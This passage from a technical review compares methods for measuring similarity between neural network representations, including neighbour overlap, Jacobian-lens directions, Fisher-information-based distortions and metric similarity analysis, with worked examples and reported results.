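where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models and τ sets how closely they must agree. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

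They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues. All 204 pairs had significant overlap in both neighbours and spanning trees, and both kinds of overlap generally rose with model size. The two scores also ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring agreement on distance reduced both scores by similar amounts:

| τ | Share of neighbour overlap that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
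|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is inevitable, because a smaller τ gives the same mismatch a lower weight. The loss at τ = 1 is about what a uniform mismatch of 17% would cause, so the models' distances are not wildly different. The stronger evidence is that the rise in similarity with model size flattened as τ fell, at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. Results were similar for video and text models, and for a distance based on local covariance.

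However, the spanning tree is a questionable measure of global structure. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, so these links make up more than half of the tree (four of the seven in the example). The two measures therefore overlap by construction, which could explain part of the correlation of 0.968. A better test of global convergence would count only the links that join large groups, such as d–e.

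Local and global results did differ when the distance requirement was very strict. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of model pairs still had significant local similarity, while 40.2% had significant spanning-tree similarity. Both teams agree that exact distances converge weakly at best. This suggests that a cluster found in one capable model may have a counterpart in another, but its size and distance from other clusters may differ.

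### Agreement between Jacobian lenses

Activations show how models arrange inputs but not how later layers use those activations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compare models by their Jacobian-lens directions. Adding one of these directions to a model's activations makes the model more likely to produce a particular word. If "dog" and "puppy" have similar directions, adding the direction for one also makes the other more likely.

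For 23 language models from five families, they computed the angles between the directions for 1,456 words and compared these angles across models with CKA. They used a corrected version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated representations, and they compared models at fixed relative depths instead of searching for the best pair of layers. Gröger and colleagues' objections therefore don't apply to this result. For models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the models' depth.

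Much of this similarity comes from the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into word scores. Comparing its rows alone gave a CKA of 0.64, and models with random layer weights but an intact unembedding matrix gave 0.57. The trained layers therefore add to the similarity but don't account for most of it. Similarity increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

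Murphy and Brostow also tested whether a rotation could carry directions from one model to another. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words, applied it to 300 others, and used the rotated directions to steer the second model. They compared the effects on thousands of other words with the effects of the second model's own directions. The rank correlation was 0.72 in late layers and 0.78 in middle layers, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for the best linear map. A rotation can therefore transfer most of what a linear map can, without stretching the space. Rotations fitted on ordinary activations worked about as well between language models, so the Jacobian lens was not essential to this result.

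The method also partly worked between language models and image classifiers that had not been trained on text. Steering a classifier with a rotated word direction raised the matching class's score 23% as much as steering with the classifier's own direction. For transfer from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20%. Related classes shared about two thirds of the increase, which means that much of what transferred was a broad category rather than a specific object.

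Activations and derivatives differed more clearly in self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without labels. Their activations resembled those of language models, but their Jacobian-lens directions did not. Murphy and Brostow suggest that these directions agree only when models are trained with a meaningful output, such as a word or class. But the lens averages derivatives over many inputs, so none of these results shows whether two models respond alike to a change in a single input.

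### Neighbours in a dataset and small changes to an input

"Local" means different things in the convergence dispute and in the analysis of derivatives. In the dispute, it refers to a photograph's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 others, which are different photographs and may differ from it in nearly every pixel. A derivative describes the effect of slight changes to the same photograph.

Two networks can have identical activations on a whole dataset and very different derivatives at every point in it. Suppose that one network represents an angle t as (cos t, sin t, 0) and another as

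(cos t, sin t, 0.01 sin 1000t).

At 1,000 evenly spaced angles starting from zero, the last coordinate is zero, so the two networks' activations are identical and CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1. But in the second network, a small change in t at any of these angles moves the last coordinate ten times as fast as it moves the point round the circle. The pullback metric is therefore 1 for the first network and 101 for the second, a difference that no score based only on these activations can detect.

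Matching derivatives don't guarantee a matching global arrangement either. A plain circle with a radius of 6.2 has the same pullback metric as the toy curve with ten frequencies, 38.5 at every angle, so the two also have the same Fisher information if the noise is equal and independent in each coordinate. But opposite points on the circle are 12.4 apart, and no two points on the toy curve are more than 2 apart. CKA between the two is still 0.32, because it ignores overall size. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) illustrates this with groups of neurons that each respond most to a preferred angle, such as the orientation of an edge. Making each neuron respond to a narrower range of angles bends the group's responses into more dimensions, but it doesn't necessarily change how Fisher information is distributed over angles.

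In principle, a complete set of distances, including those between arbitrarily similar stimuli, determines the Fisher information, but a finite dataset lacks the smallest distances. Derivatives also miss some changes that are visible in activations. For example, adding the same vector to the activations for every cat picture could change CKA considerably, but *Beyond Activation Alignment* points out that such constant shifts leave derivatives unchanged.

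### Image changes that separate networks

Two networks can have the same eigen-distortions, the image changes to which they are most and least sensitive, but differ in their sensitivity to other changes. For example, suppose the Fisher information matrices at a three-pixel image are diagonal, with entries 16, 9 and 1 for network A and 16, 4 and 1 for network B. Both networks are most sensitive to the first pixel and least sensitive to the third. They differ only in their sensitivity to the second pixel, which is higher for A.

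Zhou and colleagues (2023) instead look for the changes u that maximise and minimise the ratio

uᵀF_A u / uᵀF_B u,

where F_A and F_B are the two Fisher information matrices. Setting the ratio's derivative to zero gives

F_A u = λF_B u,

where λ is the value of the ratio. The solutions are called generalised eigenvectors, and those with the largest and smallest λ are the generalised eigen-distortions. In the example, the largest λ is 9/4, for a change to the second pixel.

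Feather and colleagues extend this method to more than two networks. Let d_A(u) = √(uᵀF_A u) be network A's sensitivity to the change u. The pair of changes u and v that gives the largest and smallest ratios also maximises

|log(d_A(u)/d_B(u)) − log(d_A(v)/d_B(v))|.

Grouping the terms by network instead of by image change turns this into |ℓ_A − ℓ_B|, where

ℓ_A = log(d_A(u)/d_A(v)).

Each network A now has one number, ℓ_A, which measures how much more sensitive it is to u than to v. Multiplying all of a network's sensitivities by the same factor does not change this number. For N networks, Feather and colleagues choose u and v to maximise the sum of (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)² over all pairs of networks. This sum is proportional to the variance of the N numbers, so they call u and v principal distortions, by analogy with PCA.

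Two distortions per image are enough to compare any number of networks, which matters if people have to judge how visible the distortions are. Testing the eigen-distortions of N networks takes 2N distorted images. With principal distortions, an experimenter could discard the networks that match human judgements worst and compute a new pair for the rest. If each round halved the number of networks, 16 networks would need about 8 distorted images instead of 32.

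Feather and colleagues first compared two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50. On 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured or high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas. The same difference appeared when they retrained the networks from new random weights.

They then added versions of both networks trained on images with altered textures, which pushes a network to recognise objects by shape. The principal distortions still separated the networks by architecture, AlexNet from ResNet50, rather than by training. When they instead added versions trained to resist adversarial examples, which are small image changes designed to cause mistakes, the distortions separated the networks by training. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones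 were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

A method that searches for the largest difference will always find some difference, so the results are informative mainly because the same kinds of distortion appeared across photographs and, for the first comparison, across newly trained networks. The results also show which image changes affect one network more than another, which an activation-based score such as CKA can't show. But like eigen-distortions, principal distortions may be misleading for changes large enough to see.

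### Comparing sensitivity across many inputs

Metric similarity analysis (MSA) gives a single score for how differently two networks stretch the space of inputs. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, start from the networks' pullback metrics at an input, find the generalised eigenvalues, and compute

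1 − √(λ_min / λ_max).

This value is zero if one metric is a multiple of the other and approaches 1 as their shapes become more different. It contains the same information as the maximum of |ℓ_A − ℓ_B| in the two-network problem, but on a scale from 0 to 1. For the three-pixel example, it is 0.33. MSA averages this value over the inputs.

MSA doesn't depend on how a representation curves through activation space. If one network represents a flat sheet of inputs as a plane and another represents it as a rolled-up sheet, the two differ greatly under Procrustes and CKA. The difference under MSA is zero, because rolling a sheet doesn't change distances along it.

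The main experiment used small networks with one hidden layer to classify points in a square. Networks that start with small weights learn features suited to the task, while those that start with large weights stay close to their random starting point. The two kinds of network were nearly identical under Procrustes, but under MSA they were clearly different compared with the variation between networks of the same kind. The networks with small starting weights had stretched the space near the boundaries between classes, which was hard to see in a PCA plot of the activations.

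In another test, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained two kinds of network to remember a pair of angles. Representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between activations, scored a trained network of the first kind as equally similar to trained and untrained networks of the second. MSA distinguished the networks by both architecture and training.

MSA also discards the overall amount of stretching at each input, so two networks that stretch all directions equally, but by different amounts in different places, get a distance of zero. If the inputs vary in only one dimension, there is only one eigenvalue, so the distance is always zero. The method needs coordinates for the inputs, which natural images and text rarely have. For an image generator, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino avoided this problem by interpolating between the embeddings of four prompts, which restricted the comparison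 to a small two-dimensional set.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* instead averages the metrics over a dataset before comparing them. For a chosen set of K input directions, the columns of P, each network's summary is

G = average over inputs of (J(x)P)ᵀ(J(x)P).

The score uses all the generalised eigenvalues of the two summaries, not just the largest and smallest. Averaging metrics avoids the cancellation that affects the mean Jacobian, but it can hide differences in where each network is sensitive. For example, if one network is sensitive to direction A at some inputs and direction B at others, and a second network has the reverse pattern, their averages can be identical.

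One test of the score was to match each layer of a small eight-layer image network with the corresponding layer in an independently trained copy. The table compares the averaged summary with two methods that compare metrics at each image and then average the scores. All three used input directions from PCA.

| Method | 16 directions | 128 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average the metrics, then compare | 77.5% | 81.5% |
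| Compare at each image, using all eigenvalues | 83.2% | 56.9% |
| Compare at each image, using the formula from MSA | 39.9% | 31.5% |

Comparing metrics image by image worked best with few directions and much worse with many. A single image may give almost no response in some directions, and the resulting tiny eigenvalues can dominate the comparison. Averaging over images makes such directions rarer. The third method is a simplified version of MSA, so its low accuracy is only weak evidence against the full method.

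With 768 directions, the averaged summary recognised corresponding layers with 93.8% accuracy. Linear CKA reached 94.4% using only activations, so derivatives gave no advantage on this task. CCA scored 12.5%, the same as guessing, as expected from Kornblith and colleagues' theorem when layers have more units than there are test images (1,024 here).

Derivatives were more useful for finding specific differences between groups of networks. In another experiment, *Beyond Activation Alignment* subtracts one group's average summary from another's and uses the leading eigenvectors of the difference to construct smooth image distortions. On new images and new networks, these distortions separated ordinary networks from three kinds of adversarially trained networks, but they separated two of the adversarial training methods from each other only weakly.

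A final comparison used recordings from the visual cortex of mice looking at striped patterns. The task was to identify which brain area a set of neurons came from by finding the most similar recording from another mouse. Fisher information, averaged over patterns and adjusted for the measured noise, gave the correct area 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% for guessing. Without the noise adjustment, its accuracy fell to 22.2%, so most of its advantage depended on information about noise that an ordinary deterministic network does not provide. When the task was to identify the depth of neurons within one area, CKA did slightly better, at 48.3% compared with 46.6% for Fisher information.
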